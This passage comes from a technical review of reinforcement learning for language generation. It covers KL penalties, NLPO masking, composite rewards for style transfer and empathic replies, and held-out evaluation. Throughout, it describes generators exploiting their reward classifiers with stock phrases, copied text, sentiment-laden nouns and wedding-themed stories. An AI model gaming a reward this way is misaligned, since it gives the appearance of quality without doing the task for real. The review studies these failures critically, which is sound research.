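With full credit for every token, PPO's perplexity was almost as high as in the run without a drift limit, even though the KL penalty was still active. Sentiment rose only a little. Variety did not fall, so stock phrases probably don't fully explain the high perplexity. Ramamurthy and colleagues attribute the result to unstable training and exploitation of the reward.

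Discounting could help because it reduces the final score's influence on an early token but not that token's own KL penalty, which in effect makes the limit on drift stricter at the beginning of the text. This would not explain why perplexity was also higher at γ = 0.5. The paper also gives two different values for its standard discount, 0.95 in the text and 0.99 in the list of settings for film reviews. Ziegler and colleagues used γ = 1 with far more samples, so discounting is worth testing but not always required.

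### Chit-chat and the intent of a reply

A limit on drift cannot supply a quality that the reward ignores, as another experiment by Ramamurthy and colleagues illustrates. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, given up to five previous turns. A classifier labelled each generated reply with an intent, such as giving information, asking a question or making a request. The reward gave a weight of 0.75 to whether this label matched the intent of the real reply, and 0.25 to METEOR, a measure of word overlap with the real reply.

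Reinforcement learning generally improved intent accuracy and the other automatic scores. Human ratings were more mixed.

| Training | Coherence | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.84 | 3.20 |
| Imitation | 3.96 | 3.59 |
| PPO | 4.18 | 3.32 |
| Imitation, then PPO | 3.99 | 3.48 |

Raters scored replies for coherence, labeled on the rating form as "Fluency/Grammaticality", and for quality, meaning how appropriate a reply was in context. PPO made replies significantly more coherent than the untrained model's, but not significantly better in quality. Its replies were significantly lower in quality than those of the model trained by imitation, and adding PPO after imitation did not improve quality over imitation alone.

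A PPO reply can read well and still be a poor answer. When asked about oolong tea, the model replied, "I have, but it's not as strong as Oulong tea." The reply is grammatical and gives information, but it compares the tea with itself. An intent label is too broad to distinguish this from a sensible answer.

Agreement among the raters was again low, with alpha between 0.11 and 0.25 across all the systems tested. The broad pattern of better wording without clearly better answers is plausible, but small differences in the table are not a good basis for choosing a method.

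### Masking unlikely words

Ramamurthy and colleagues suspected that training becomes unstable because the generator chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step. Their algorithm, Natural Language Policy Optimization (NLPO), adds a mask to PPO that limits this choice. NLPO keeps a copy of the generator and refreshes it periodically. At each step, it finds the smallest set of tokens whose total probability under the copy exceeds a threshold, usually 0.9, and sets the generator's probability for every other token to zero.

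Suppose that after "it was a", the copy gives "joy" a probability of 0.50, "treat" 0.30, "delight" 0.12, and all other tokens a combined 0.08. The first three add up to 0.92, so the generator can choose only among them. It cannot pick an odd token that happens to score well, and therefore cannot learn to repeat it.

With a KL target of 0.1, NLPO reached a sentiment of 0.611 and a perplexity of 33.8, almost the same as PPO. Distinct-2 was slightly higher, at 0.286 compared with 0.278, and human ratings were nearly identical. After tuning the mask, Ramamurthy and colleagues got 0.637 for sentiment and 32.7 for perplexity. These are better than PPO's 0.605 and 33.5, but NLPO had more settings to tune, so the comparison may not be fair. In the chit-chat experiment, NLPO variants had the best automatic scores, but the one trained after imitation got 3.58 for quality, compared with 3.59 for imitation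 alone.

The mask did not work as a substitute for the KL penalty. Without the penalty, NLPO's sentiment was 0.858, its perplexity 41.4 and its distinct-2 0.201, about the same as PPO without a limit. It makes sense that the mask would not block stock phrases, since they consist of ordinary words that are already likely in context. The mask also comes from a recent copy of the generator instead of the original model, so it becomes even less likely to block a phrase as the phrase becomes more common.

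### Training the plan but not the wording

Some researchers add an ordinary language-modelling loss to the reinforcement learning objective, as Niu and Bansal did for politeness. The loss draws the generator towards a particular collection of human text, whereas a KL penalty draws it towards the reference model's probabilities.

Yarats and Lewis (2018), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, compared this with a stricter limit. Their models negotiated over how to divide books, hats and balls, which each side valued differently. The reward was the value of the items a model obtained, not a classifier's score. But the language could deteriorate in the same way, because a model negotiating against another model could learn to earn high rewards with unintelligible strings of words.

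Yarats and Lewis's generator first chooses one of 50 plans, then writes a message that carries it out. It learns the plans from how messages affect the rest of a negotiation, so "i need the books and the hat" and "i can give you the balls but i need the hat and books" can belong to the same plan. During reinforcement learning, they trained only the part that chooses the plan and froze the part that writes the words.

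They compared this with training every part, with and without added language modelling. They measured how far each model had moved from human language by its perplexity on human dialogues. Training only the planning part gave a better trade-off between reward and perplexity than either alternative. A model trained this way also repeated one of its own messages in only 1% of dialogues, compared with 12% when all parts were trainable and language modelling was mixed in. Repeating a demand until the other side gives in works against some models, but it would annoy a person.

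People who negotiated with the models rated the models' language from 1 to 5. The two-stage model's rating fell from 3.68 before reinforcement learning to 3.60 after it, and an ordinary word-by-word model's fell from 3.56 to 3.52. The two-stage model was rated higher both times, but these ratings don't show that freezing the wording protected it better. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the two-stage model's dialogues with people from 3.1 turns to 6.5, about the length of dialogues between two people.

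Freezing the wording suits a reward that depends mainly on what a model proposes. It would be less useful for politeness or sentiment, where the classifier is supposed to reward wording too. Peng and colleagues trained a single attention head, a looser version of the same idea that limits how much of the model can change but doesn't separate content from style.

### Wedding parties

A generator can stay fluent and still lose variety in what it writes about. According to a 2022 online post, researchers at OpenAI accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a positive-sentiment reward model. Its stories all ended up at a wedding party, whatever the prompt. The transitions usually made sense, but in at least one case the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

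One explanation in the discussion below the post was that the reward model measured sentiment poorly and gave weddings much higher scores than other happy events. A wedding would then be the highest-scoring continuation for every story, which fits the formula for the ideal generator under a weak penalty.

The post gives no counts and does not report the KL divergence, so it is not evidence about how often this happens. Still, the drift could be small. If one in a thousand of the reference model's continuations led to a wedding, always writing about weddings would require a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats, less than the 10 that Ziegler and colleagues allowed in their human sentiment task. Counting topics over many outputs would reveal the change, but perplexity might not, since a story about a wedding can be fluent.

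Training a model to imitate texts selected for their high scores can also reduce variety. The same post discussed collapse in OpenAI's text-davinci-002. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* points out that OpenAI trained this model by imitation on highly rated samples, although many people assumed it had used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It also reports stronger collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, some of which had higher entropy than their base models.

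### Does the penalty itself make summaries neutral?

*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, August 2026) argued that the KL penalty can be the main cause of a side effect, here a loss of emotion in summaries. The researchers used PPO with a preference reward to train Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to summarise news articles and emotional Reddit posts. These models' summaries were less emotional than those of the reference model, which had learned by imitation.

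The main measure is the variance of sentiment scores across summaries, which falls as more summaries become neutral. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a human summary.

| Training | ROUGE-L | Sentiment variance |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 35.8 | 0.210 |
| PPO with β = 0.05 | 36.2 | 0.184 |
| PPO with β = 0.1 | 36.8 | 0.121 |
| PPO with β = 0.2 | 37.1 | 0.073 |

Krasitskii and colleagues conclude that a stronger KL penalty causes more neutral summaries. But the penalty holds the generator close to the reference model, so a strong enough one should bring the variance back to 0.210. In the table, the variance moves steadily further from that value as the penalty grows. The per-token penalty should also encourage emotional words if the generator uses them less often than the reference model does. The paper does not report the KL divergence each run reached, so readers can't check whether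 a larger β kept the generator closer.

For its second argument, the paper splits the training gradient into contributions from the reward, the penalty and PPO's clipping. On emotional words, 82% of the penalty's own contribution was negative, compared with 75% for clipping and 58% for the reward. The paper reports the 82% as the penalty's share of the total negative contribution, but the three percentages add up to more than 200%, so they cannot be shares of one total. Without the size of each contribution, they do not show which one suppressed emotional words most.

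DPO also reduced sentiment variance, to between 0.141 and 0.168. DPO uses a reference model but has no separate KL penalty, so preferences for neutral summaries in the training data are a plausible cause in both cases. Under the covariance rule, any reward model that scores neutral summaries higher would have the same effect. Krasitskii and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model may contribute.

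They also tested a remedy, weakening the penalty on emotional words. At β = 0.1, weakening it by 30% raised the variance from 0.121 to 0.158, and weakening it by 50% raised it to 0.167. This is the best evidence for their explanation, because the summaries changed when they changed the penalty. But halving β for all words raised the variance to 0.184, with nearly the same ROUGE-L, so there is little sign that emotional words need special treatment. The remedy also follows the same unexplained pattern, in which a weaker penalty leaves the generator closer to the reference model.

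The paper's figures also don't support its claim that the loss of emotion was strongest in languages with complex word forms, such as Finnish and Hungarian. After training, the variance was higher in Finnish (0.163) and Hungarian (0.175) than in English (0.121), and the paper gives no figures for each language before training.

Three annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries and also found the trained model's more neutral, with an average rating of 2.1 against 3.4 for the reference model. They agreed with each other reasonably well. This makes it credible that the training made summaries less emotional, but the evidence that the KL penalty was responsible is weak. A run without the penalty would be a much better test, since the summaries should keep their emotion if the penalty is what removes it.

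## Adding rewards for fluency, meaning and coherence

A KL penalty limits how far a generator drifts, but it does not reward staying on topic or preserving a sentence's meaning. Researchers can score such qualities separately and combine the scores into a *composite reward*. For example, Meta's chatbot reward is a weighted sum of scores for hearts, helpfulness and safety.

### Sums, products and harmonic means

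Suppose a generator has to make a rude sentence polite, and three programs score each rewrite from 0 to 1 for style, meaning and fluency. The harmonic mean of these scores is three divided by the sum of their reciprocals.

| Rewrite | Style | Meaning | Fluency | Average | Product | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite but off topic | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Mediocre throughout | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.65 |

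The average, a weighted sum with equal weights, ranks the off-topic rewrite slightly ahead because its style and fluency scores make up for the lost meaning. The product and the harmonic mean rank it far behind. They also give more reward for improving the lowest score. If the off-topic rewrite's meaning score rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the average rises by only 0.03, but the product triples and the harmonic mean rises to 0.34.

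Multiplying the scores gives little training signal early on, when several of them can be near zero. If style and meaning both score 0.05, raising meaning to 0.15 adds only 0.005 to the product.

For a weighted sum with weights w_k, the covariance rule splits into one term per reward:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[g]=\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(g,r_k)$$

An added reward limits a side effect only if texts with that side effect tend to score lower on that reward. If "highly recommended" raises the sentiment score by 0.5 and the fluency reward has the same weight, the phrase must lower the fluency score by 0.5 before training stops favouring it. The phrase is fluent, so a fluency reward will hardly discourage it.

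The harmonic mean is common in evaluation. *Thank you BART! Rewarding Pre-Trained Models Improves Formality Style Transfer* (Lai, Toral and Nissim, 2021) uses it to combine style accuracy with BLEU, which here measures overlap with human rewrites. Given a formal sentence to make informal, one older system returned it unchanged and scored 0.417 for overlap and 0.004 for style. The average of these scores is 0.21, but their harmonic mean is 0.008. Luo and colleagues had already used a harmonic mean of style and content scores as a training reward, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (de Langis, Koo and Kang, 2024).

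No way of combining scores can correct a score that misses an error. In one example from Lai and colleagues, the formal sentence advised against hot dogs and against watching a film with a little sister. One of their models left out the advice about hot dogs, but its rewrite had a slightly higher harmonic mean of scores (0.75) than another model's rewrite that kept both pieces of advice (0.74).

### Rewriting reviews with three rewards

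Text style transfer means rewriting a text in a different style without changing its meaning. A composite reward for this task usually combines a style classifier with measures of fluency and similarity to the source. *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards* (Liu, Neubig and Wieting, 2020) used all three to train a GPT-2 model to turn negative reviews into positive ones and vice versa.

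Their style reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability for the target style. Their similarity reward compares the average word embeddings of the source and the rewrite, with a penalty for differences in length. The fluency reward is the source's perplexity minus the rewrite's. They also added a naturalness reward from a discriminator, a second classifier trained alongside the generator to tell its sentences from real ones. They used the policy gradient only for the similarity and fluency rewards. For style and naturalness, they approximated the sampled words with weighted averages of embeddings so that they could use the classifiers' gradients.

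The first training stage used the style classifier and a round-trip test, in which the generator had to recover the original review from its own rewrite. The second stage added the new rewards. The table gives results on Yelp reviews, with an unchanged copy of each review for comparison.

| Version | Style accuracy | Perplexity | BLEU with source | Similarity to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 91.7% | 392 | 51.2 | 76.2 |
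| Without the fluency rewards | 92.1% | 348 | 51.4 | 79.8 |
| BLEU as the meaning reward | 91.3% | 315 | 59.4 | 81.8 |
| All rewards | 94.2% | 292 | 52.6 | 81.6 |
| Unchanged review | 4.1% | 204 | 100 | 100 |

Removing the fluency rewards raised perplexity by 56 and slightly lowered both style accuracy and similarity. Liu and colleagues did not remove the style or meaning reward outright, but the last row shows that without a style classifier, the remaining rewards would favour copying the review, which gives perfect similarity and lower perplexity than any trained version.

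Even with a style classifier, the generator almost copied its input when the researchers left out the discriminator and the fluency reward. It put a strongly emotional word at the start of each sentence and changed little else. This version reached 95.2% style accuracy and overlapped with human rewrites as much as the final model did. When the researchers deleted the first word of every output, its accuracy fell to 58.4%, while the same deletion lowered the final model's accuracy only from 94.2% to 88.2%. The researchers report that they needed the discriminator because the fluency reward alone was not sensitive enough to prevent this behavior.

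On Amazon reviews, the generator exploited the style classifier by using nouns associated with the target sentiment. "Game" appears mostly in negative reviews in that collection, so one rewrite that was meant to be negative read that beef bolognese cooked "in the game" had "turned out wonderfully". The generator used "game" 291 times in rewriting 500 positive reviews. Updating the classifier during training reduced this to 26. It also lowered style accuracy, the usual measure, from 83.2% to 62.2%, even though the model was better.

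Lai and colleagues trained their models on pairs of formal and informal sentences, and the meaning reward mattered less in that setting. Adding BLEU as the only reward helped little, while a style reward consistently raised style accuracy. They suggest that pretrained models fine-tuned on the pairs already preserve most of the content.

### A product that sacrifices meaning

A later system multiplies its three scores. In *Style Transfer with Multi-iteration Preference Optimization*, Liu and May (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to write in 11 styles, including those of Shakespeare and tweets. They measured fluency with a classifier trained to recognise grammatically acceptable sentences. Their method samples many rewrites, pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring one, much as DPO does.

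The rewrite with the higher product of scores in a pair can still be worse in one respect. Suppose one rewrite scores 0.9 for style, 0.6 for meaning and 0.9 for fluency, a product of 0.49, and another scores 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, a product of 0.24. Training the model to prefer the first rewrite teaches it to give up meaning for style. When many pairs favored rewrites that were worse in the same respect, the model's output got worse in that respect.

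Liu and May therefore raised each score to a power:

$$R=\text{style}^{\alpha}\cdot\text{meaning}^{\beta}\cdot\text{fluency}^{\gamma}$$

Before each round, they chose the powers (written β, but unrelated to the KL penalty) by counting how often the preferred rewrite was worse on each score. Without the powers, the final product was slightly higher, but similarity of meaning fell severely. With them, only fluency declined, and the drop was slight. This may be because their rule for choosing the powers leaves fluency with the most pairs in which the preferred rewrite is worse.

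Liu and May's ablation removes the weighting but none of the three scores. In human ratings from 0 to 1, their final model scored 0.75 for meaning and 0.80 for fluency, while a competing system trained with Quark scored 0.62 for meaning and 0.92 for fluency. They also found repetitions and invented content in some rewrites, which they take as a sign that their reward misses part of what they want.

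### Making replies more empathic

Generic replies are a particular risk when the target attribute is empathy, because "I understand how you feel" suits almost any conversation. *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents PARTNER, a system that rewrites replies from volunteers on a peer-support site. It chooses where to insert or replace a sentence and writes the new sentence. For example, it added "It's hard to find others who can relate" to the reply "I feel the same."

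Let S be the post from the person seeking support, R the original reply and R̂ the rewritten one. The reward has four terms:

$$r=w_e\big[f(\hat R)-f(R)\big]+w_f\,p_{\text{LM}}(\hat R)^{1/N}+w_c\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k} p_{\text{coh}}(C,R_l)+\frac{w_m}{2}\big[\log p(\hat R\mid S)+\log p(S\mid\hat R)\big]$$

- The empathy term is the change in a classifier's score, f, which runs from 0 to 6. The classifier looks for emotional reactions, signs of understanding, and questions that explore the person's feelings.
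- The fluency term is the inverse of perplexity under GPT-2, for a reply of N words.
- The coherence term is the average probability, from another classifier, that the new sentence C belongs with each of the k nearby sentences R_l.
- The last term is meant to encourage both specificity and diversity. Its second half is high when a language model can guess the post from the reply, which is hard if the reply is "I understand how you feel".

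Sharma and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 for each term and settled on 1 for empathy, 10 for fluency and 0.1 for the other two. They started from a model trained by imitation, and the training loss contains no KL penalty.

| Version | Change in empathy | Perplexity | Specificity | Coherence | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.75 | 7.19 | 0.903 | 0.294 | 0.424 |
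| All rewards | 1.64 | 7.36 | 0.905 | 0.303 | 0.381 |
| Without coherence | 1.61 | 7.28 | 0.906 | 0.301 | 0.384 |
| Without specificity and diversity | 1.61 | 7.33 | 0.905 | 0.308 | 0.386 |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the gain in empathy but made the replies less varied, although one reward was meant to keep them varied. Removing that reward made the replies slightly more varied, and removing the coherence reward barely changed coherence. The coherence reward has a weight of 0.1, so even a rise in coherence from 0 to 1 adds no more to the total reward than a tenth of a point of empathy.

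Every version includes the fluency reward, so its contribution is unknown. At the average perplexities in the table, the drop in fluency lowered the reward by about 0.03 points even with a weight of 10, compared with a gain of 0.89 for empathy. Something else, such as the imitation stage, might have kept perplexity from rising much.

Six graduate students in clinical psychology compared pairs of replies. They preferred PARTNER for empathy and specificity over every dialogue and rewriting system tested, though they found one of those systems more fluent. On empathy, they preferred the full version to each version missing a reward about 55% of the time. The paper reports this as statistically significant, but the margin is narrow for 50 to 100 examples per comparison. Rewrites by human experts beat PARTNER's 80–90% of the time on empathy, fluency and specificity.

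### Matching the empathy of a real reply

PARTNER earns more reward for every additional sign of empathy. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation*, instead rewarded a generator for showing as much empathy as the person who actually replied. Three classifiers label emotional reaction, understanding and exploration in the real reply as absent, weak or strong. The reward is

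$$r=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{3}\text{cross-entropy}_i\Big)=p_1\,p_2\,p_3$$

where p_i is the probability that classifier i gives the generated reply for the level found in the real one. This is a product, so with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 the reward is only 0.08. If the real reply asked no question, adding one will probably lower this reward, whereas it could raise PARTNER's.

Ma and colleagues used PPO to train a T5 model with 220 million parameters. "Empathy match" in the table is an F1 score for how well the empathy levels in the generated replies agree with those in the real replies. It comes from the same classifiers as the reward.

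| Version | Perplexity | Distinct-2 | Empathy match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 11.95 | 25.2% | 65.7 |
| Empathy reward and KL penalty | 12.90 | 29.0% | 69.4 |
| Without the KL penalty | 14.49 | 29.9% | 68.9 |
| Without the empathy reward | 12.10 | 25.1% | 65.9 |

Variety increased in this experiment but fell in PARTNER's training. The difference could arise because the target level of empathy changes between conversations, so no stock reply is right for all of them. The two experiments also differ in model, task and training method, so a fair test would train the same generator with each reward. The perplexity figure for the version without the KL penalty makes it look better than it would have after full training, because perplexity kept rising and the researchers stopped at 600 training steps instead of 1,600.

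Matching real replies requires a human reply for every training conversation, and if those replies show little empathy, the generator learns to show little too. Human raters gave the trained model 3.73 out of 5 for empathy and ChatGPT 4.19. They did not rate the T5 model from before reinforcement learning, so the ratings do not measure the reward's effect.

### Letting the weights change

PARTNER's reward weights stay fixed throughout training, but *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation* (Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, 2024) adjusts its weights during training. A reflection is a counsellor's statement that restates or deepens what a client has said. The paper uses three rewards: a classifier's score for the quality of the reflection, inverse perplexity, and a classifier's score for coherence with the client's message.

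Their method, DynaOpt, uses a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial and error which of several options pays best:

1. The bandit picks one of the three rewards, or picks "do nothing".
2. If it picked a reward, the program increases that reward's weight.
3. The generator trains for a while on the weighted sum.
4. The program measures how much all three scores improved on held-out prompts, and uses the total to update the bandit's future choices.

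The table shows changes relative to a model trained by imitation, averaged over five runs. The edit rate measures how much a reply differs from the client's own words.

| Training | Reflection | Fluency | Coherence | Edit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward at a time, in rotation | −5.0% | +11.4% | +5.5% | −8.8% |
| One reward at a time, chosen by a bandit | −3.0% | +9.5% | +5.4% | −7.0% |
| Equal weights | +4.5% | +8.1% | +5.4% | −6.3% |
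| DynaOpt | +7.8% | +7.0% | +5.0% | −4.9% |

Training on one reward at a time made the reflections worse. Weighting the rewards equally avoided this, and DynaOpt improved reflection further but slightly lowered the other two scores. In a human evaluation of 100 replies per system, DynaOpt also scored highest for reflection, with 32 out of 100 compared with 28 for equal weights. A simple reflection would score 50, so most replies were still poor.

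### Combining several styles

The final version of *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (de Langis, Koo and Kang, 2024) compares ways to reward two styles at once. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to continue the first four words of tweets, film reviews and Wikipedia articles in a combination of styles, such as negative and informal.

Their dynamic weighting recalculates the weights for every text. If p_i is the classifier's probability for target style i, the reward is

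$$R=\sum_i w_i\,(1-p_i),\qquad w_i=\begin{cases}+n_i & \text{if } p_i>0.5\\ -n_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where n_i is the size of the gradient of classifier i's loss, divided by the total over all classifiers. For a two-class classifier, the size is proportional to 1 − p_i. A text that is informal with probability 0.9 but negative with probability only 0.2 gets weights of 0.11 and 0.89 and a reward of −0.70, almost all of it due to the missing negativity.

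The printed formula gives a reward of 0.4 when both probabilities are 0.6 and only 0.1 when both are 0.9, so the model has no incentive to exaggerate a style. But the paper also describes the method as a plain weighted sum of the classifier outputs, which would create that incentive, and it is unclear which version produced the results.

| Reward for negative and informal text | Both styles present | Perplexity | Repeated word pairs |
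|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of probabilities | 38.5% | 76.6 | 0.28 |
| Sum of unbounded raw scores | 52.7% | 98.9 | 0.16 |
| Sum of +1 or −1 per style | 56.8% | 32.3 | 0.28 |
| Dynamic weighting | 60.3% | 31.5 | 0.17 |

The +1 or −1 reward depends only on whether each probability is at least 0.5, yet it did nearly as well as dynamic weighting. For negative and formal text it did slightly better, producing both styles in 38.9% of outputs compared with 37.5%, with lower perplexity and less repetition. Giving no extra reward for extreme scores may therefore matter as much as adjusting the weights.

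Models trained on raw scores with too weak a KL penalty often became highly repetitive. De Langis and colleagues give this example of negative, informal text: "I don't know what to say, I don't know what to do." They discarded runs whose KL divergence exceeded 20 and favoured models without such repetition, so the table understates how often these rewards fail.

De Langis and colleagues suggest that rare combinations of styles are harder to learn. Negative and formal text rose from 7% of outputs to 37.5%, while positive and formal text rose from 35% to 70.3%. But the odds of the rarer combination grew more, by a factor of 8 compared with 4.4. Its low final share may be due more to its low starting share than to how well the reward worked.

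### Changed facts and uncontrolled styles

Untargeted styles also changed. Joy was more common in positive text when it was formal than when it was informal, and the same was true of anger in negative text. Sentiment alone does not explain these differences, because the models in each pair had the same target sentiment. The classifiers or the reference model may link formality with certain emotions.

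Factual claims also varied between models. Given "Dwight is a city", the original Llama model and the positive formal model put it in Illinois, the negative formal model put it in Michigan, and both informal models put it in Iowa. "Alan Thomas" was a footballer in the original model's text, a composer in another version's and an actor in a third's.

These examples don't establish De Langis and colleagues' conclusion that controlling style considerably alters a model's factual knowledge. The comparison is with the original model's claims, not with the truth, and a model that samples its words might produce contradictory claims on two attempts without any further training. Measuring factual accuracy over many samples from each model would separate the effect of training from chance. The style rewards offered no protection against factual errors, since a formal sentence scores as well with Michigan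 as with Illinois.

### Predictable text and copied text

Inverse perplexity is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a language model gives each word. If each word of a four-word phrase has a probability of 0.05, the phrase scores 0.05. If the generator repeats the phrase three more times, and the language model gives each repeated word a probability of 0.9, the score rises to 0.44. Common phrases also score well because the language model gives their words high probabilities, and a short stock reply avoids the unusual words that a specific reply needs.

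The scale also favours the wrong improvements, because it rewards making predictable text more predictable far more than it rewards repairing garbled text. Reducing perplexity from 200 to 100 adds only 0.005 to the score, while reducing it from 10 to 5 adds 0.1. A KL penalty already discourages text that is unlikely under the reference model, so this reward may add little protection.

Min and colleagues compared inverse perplexity with experts' ratings of fluency. Both columns run from 0 to 100. C-DynaOpt is a version of DynaOpt whose bandit also receives the current weights and scores.

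| System | Fluency reward | Fluency rated by experts |
|---|---|---|
| One reward at a time, chosen by a bandit | 47.4 | 55.9 |
| C-DynaOpt | 46.6 | 58.9 |
| DynaOpt | 46.3 | 59.4 |
| Equal weights | 45.7 | 60.3 |

The two measures rank the systems in opposite order. The differences are small and there are only four systems, so this could be chance, but it doesn't support using inverse perplexity to choose among them.

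Rewards for similarity and coherence encourage copying. In the Yelp experiment, "great this was my first stop in looking for a wedding dress" scored 95.2 for similarity to its source, while the more natural "this was my best stop" version scored 81.9. With BLEU as the meaning reward, the generator put "great" at the front more often, because changing a word inside the sentence breaks up more matching phrases. The counselling models also copied, as their lower edit rates show. Their coherence classifier had learned to tell real replies from randomly matched ones, and a reply that repeats the client's words is unlikely to look like a random match.

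More recent systems still reward similarity. *Empathy-R1* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to answer long Chinese-language requests for mental health support. A reply earns one point if it follows a prescribed format, with written reasoning before the answer, and another if the answer's embedding is close enough to the question's. A bad answer in the right format therefore earns as much as a good answer in the wrong format. If four replies in a group score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1, so GRPO neither reinforces nor discourages the two replies that scored 1, whichever point they earned.

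The threshold removes any reward for making an acceptable answer even more similar to the question. Yao and colleagues also trained the embedding model to reject generic sentences and replies with the wrong emotion, which should lower the reward for stock phrases of comfort. Their rejected examples do not include answers that merely restate the question, so a generator might still earn the point that way.

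## How to find out what the training changed

Yao and colleagues could not use their similarity score to check whether the generator had learned to restate the question, because the generator was rewarded for raising that score. Finding side effects requires measurements that were not part of the reward, and even those miss some side effects.

### Circular evaluation and held-out evaluators

Training is meant to raise the classifier's score, so a higher score shows only that the optimisation worked. The Sudoku classifiers' scores rose even though most of the grids were invalid.

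A *held-out evaluator* is a classifier or a group of people that judges the outputs and had no part in training. How much it adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the training classifier. Write the training classifier's score as r = q + e, where q is the true quality of a text and e is the classifier's error, and write the held-out evaluator's score as h = q + e′. If neither error is correlated with quality, the covariance rule gives

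$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}[q]=\mathrm{Var}(q),\qquad \frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}[h]=\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Cov}(e,e')$$

The held-out evaluator overstates the improvement by the covariance between its errors and the reward classifier's errors. If both are sentiment classifiers trained on the same film reviews, both would probably score "highly recommended" too high, so the evaluator would show a gain that isn't real.

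*Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that did about equally well on familiar data but whose scores diverged on unfamiliar data. When an output was selected because one model scored it highest, other models built from the same pretrained model tended to overrate it too. A held-out evaluator should therefore be built from a different pretrained model, and preferably trained on different labels. *Judge the Judges* (2019), which compared ways to evaluate machine-written reviews, found that classifiers trained on faulty labels were the evaluators most affected by those faults, while measures of word overlap were more robust.

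Switching to a judge model doesn't guarantee an independent evaluation. *OffsetBias* (2024) reports that the judge models of the time performed poorly on almost every surface bias tested, and did worse than reward models. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) found that evaluators built on language models favour text from similar models, even when that text is no better.

Some laboratory studies use a large "gold" reward model in place of people. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of replies, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. Researchers can then measure exactly how far the training reward departs from the gold model's scores, but they cannot detect the gold model's own shortcuts.

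A test can be circular too. Liu and colleagues trained their direct grammar reward on the datasets behind BLiMP and Zorro, so neither is an independent test of that reward. The reward also made generated sentences more grammatical according to a classifier trained on children's conversations, which is more convincing evidence.

Liu, Miao and colleagues used a cleaner design to evaluate the edited reward models. Their paired runs shared the same starting model, prompts, KL penalty and schedule, and differed only in the reward. A judge that took no part in training rated the quality of replies to 100 new prompts, with instructions to ignore superficial style. Under separate instructions, it also assessed attributes such as needless verbosity.

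### One sentence, five verdicts

Measures of fluency and grammar can disagree even about a text as short as this invented review: "Great film, great cast, great film, great cast." The verdicts below are guesses at how typical tools and raters would judge it.

| Measure | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | good | the second half repeats the first |
| Acceptability classifier | bad | there is no verb |
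| Error-correction model | good | no single word is wrong |
| Person asked about grammar | good | reviewers often write like this |
| Person asked about fluency | bad | it is repetitive |

Perplexity has several known faults. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) showed that it tends to be higher for short texts, falls when a text repeats itself and can change a lot with punctuation. It also depends on the model that computes it, so fluent informal text is likely to get a high perplexity from a model trained on formal writing (*Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*, 2023).

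Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, measured how much these faults matter. They used prompts, fine-tuning and changes to internal activations to make language models write about given topics, then had a larger model judge the fluency of the output. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and judged fluency was 0. One model repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which is easy to predict but reads badly. Another compared a sound to "the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer", the kind of original phrase that raises perplexity.

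The type-token ratio, which is distinct-1 computed on each text, correlated with judged fluency at 0.81. The correlation was probably this high because repetition was the main fault in these texts, and Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio would detect subtler damage. The ratio also falls as texts get longer, because common words recur. None of their methods was reinforcement learning.

*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) combines perplexity with variety by dividing the square of distinct-2 by the logarithm of perplexity. A varied text with a distinct-2 of 0.95 and a perplexity of 40 scores 0.24. A repetitive text with a distinct-2 of 0.50 and a perplexity of 8 scores 0.12, despite its lower perplexity. The score corrects for repetition within a text, but not across texts.

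Low perplexity is also weak evidence of good grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that a sentence's probability depends on both its grammar and how likely its message is. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. They tested five scores based on probability, one of which ranks sentences exactly as perplexity does, on a pool of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Even the best score ranked a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time. A generator can therefore lower its perplexity by writing about more common subjects, without improving its grammar. Minimal pairs hold the message nearly constant, and models got about 80% of those right, but such tests gave mixed results in the caregiver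 experiments.

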